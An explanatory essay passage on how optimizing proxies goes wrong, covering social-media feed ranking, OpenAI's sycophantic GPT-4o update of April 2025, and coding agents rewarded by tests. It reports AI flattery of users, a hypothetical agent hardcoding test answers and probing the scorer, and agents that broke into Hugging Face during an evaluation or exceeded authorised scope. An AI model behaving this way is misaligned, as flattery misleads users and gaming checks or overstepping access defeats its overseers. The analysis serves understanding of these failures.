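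In the earlier example, suppose a friend wrote the calm post and a stranger wrote the provocative one. Before the change, the calm post scores 0.10 and the provocative one scores 0.20 after the 0.75 multiplier for strangers. With the change, the calm post scores 0.25 and ranks first. But if friends wrote both posts, the scores are 0.25 and 1.02, so the provocative post leads by more than before. The change can reduce anger from strangers while increasing the reward for arguments between friends. Facebook's MSI also aimed to promote interactions between friends and family, but it did not keep divisive posts from spreading.

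It is harder to establish whether feeds change people's attitudes. Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook and Instagram that found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between political groups over periods of up to three months. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, did find an effect from a narrower change to X's feed, in which a browser extension installed by volunteers moved hostile political posts up or down. According to The Decoder, people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on the platform and gave fewer likes. A company that judged the feed by engagement alone would therefore have rejected moving hostile posts down.

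Asking people what they want also becomes less reliable if the feed influences their answers. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) summarises research on nearly 5,000 X users suggesting that turning on the ranked feed may shift political opinions in a conservative direction. The effect persisted after people returned to a chronological feed. A ranking based on stated preferences could then partly reflect opinions that an earlier ranking helped form.

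### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had relied too much on short-term feedback. The company published a longer explanation on 2 May.

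That second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its chatbots on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

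Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.6, while a signal from users scores them 0.5 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.2 on the user signal, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. Another team then adds a second signal with the same scores and weight as the user signal. Alone, this signal would also have left the candid answer ahead. With both additions, the primary signal's weight falls to 0.6, and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

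People's choices had already favoured flattery in Williams's experiment, and OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

The tests before release did not detect the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impressions against the positive results, and it released the model.

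The trial's numbers were less independent of the training than they appeared. OpenAI says it judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The new reward also came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so flattery that earned a thumbs-up in training would look like an improvement in the trial. The testers' impressions did not depend on those ratings, which is a reason to give them more weight than such a small group would normally get.

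OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some volunteers try new versions early. It also said it would block a release over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if user trials looked good. This last promise makes those problems constraints instead of terms in a sum, but it depends on someone noticing them, and OpenAI accepted that it might have to rely on impressions or imperfect measurements.

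Its first account also promised to base rewards more on long-term satisfaction and to offer a choice of personalities. Long-term satisfaction may be a better proxy than a quick thumbs-up, but people can stay satisfied for a long time with a chatbot that always agrees with them. A choice of personalities lets users make part of the trade-off themselves, including those who would choose flattery.

OpenAI's accounts are more direct evidence than an outsider's guess, because the company knows which signals it changed. But it published neither the weights nor an experiment that removed one change at a time. It called its explanation an early assessment and said user feedback had likely contributed. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that memory generally did so.

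### AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by writing and running computer code. Developers can reward a coding agent for passing automated tests. This is still a proxy for writing a correct program, though it seems more objective than asking people whether they like an answer. Suppose an agent has to write a program that converts miles to kilometres, and its reward is the share of ten tests passed. A program that does the conversion but has a rounding error passes nine. A program that just lists the ten expected answers passes all ten but fails for every other distance. Tests that the agent can't see would catch the second program, but only while they stay hidden, so an agent that maximises its score can gain from finding out how the scoring works.

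In two events in 2026, completing a task conflicted with staying within authorised scope. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

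These findings describe what the agents did and, in METR's case, their apparent motive, but they do not establish what caused the behaviour. Training may have rewarded finishing tasks more strongly than it penalised exceeding the agents' authority. If so, raising that penalty would help. If the instructions were unclear, developers would have to rewrite them. If the agents rarely met a limit in training that stood between them and a higher score, developers would have to add situations in which the right action is to stop and leave the task unfinished.
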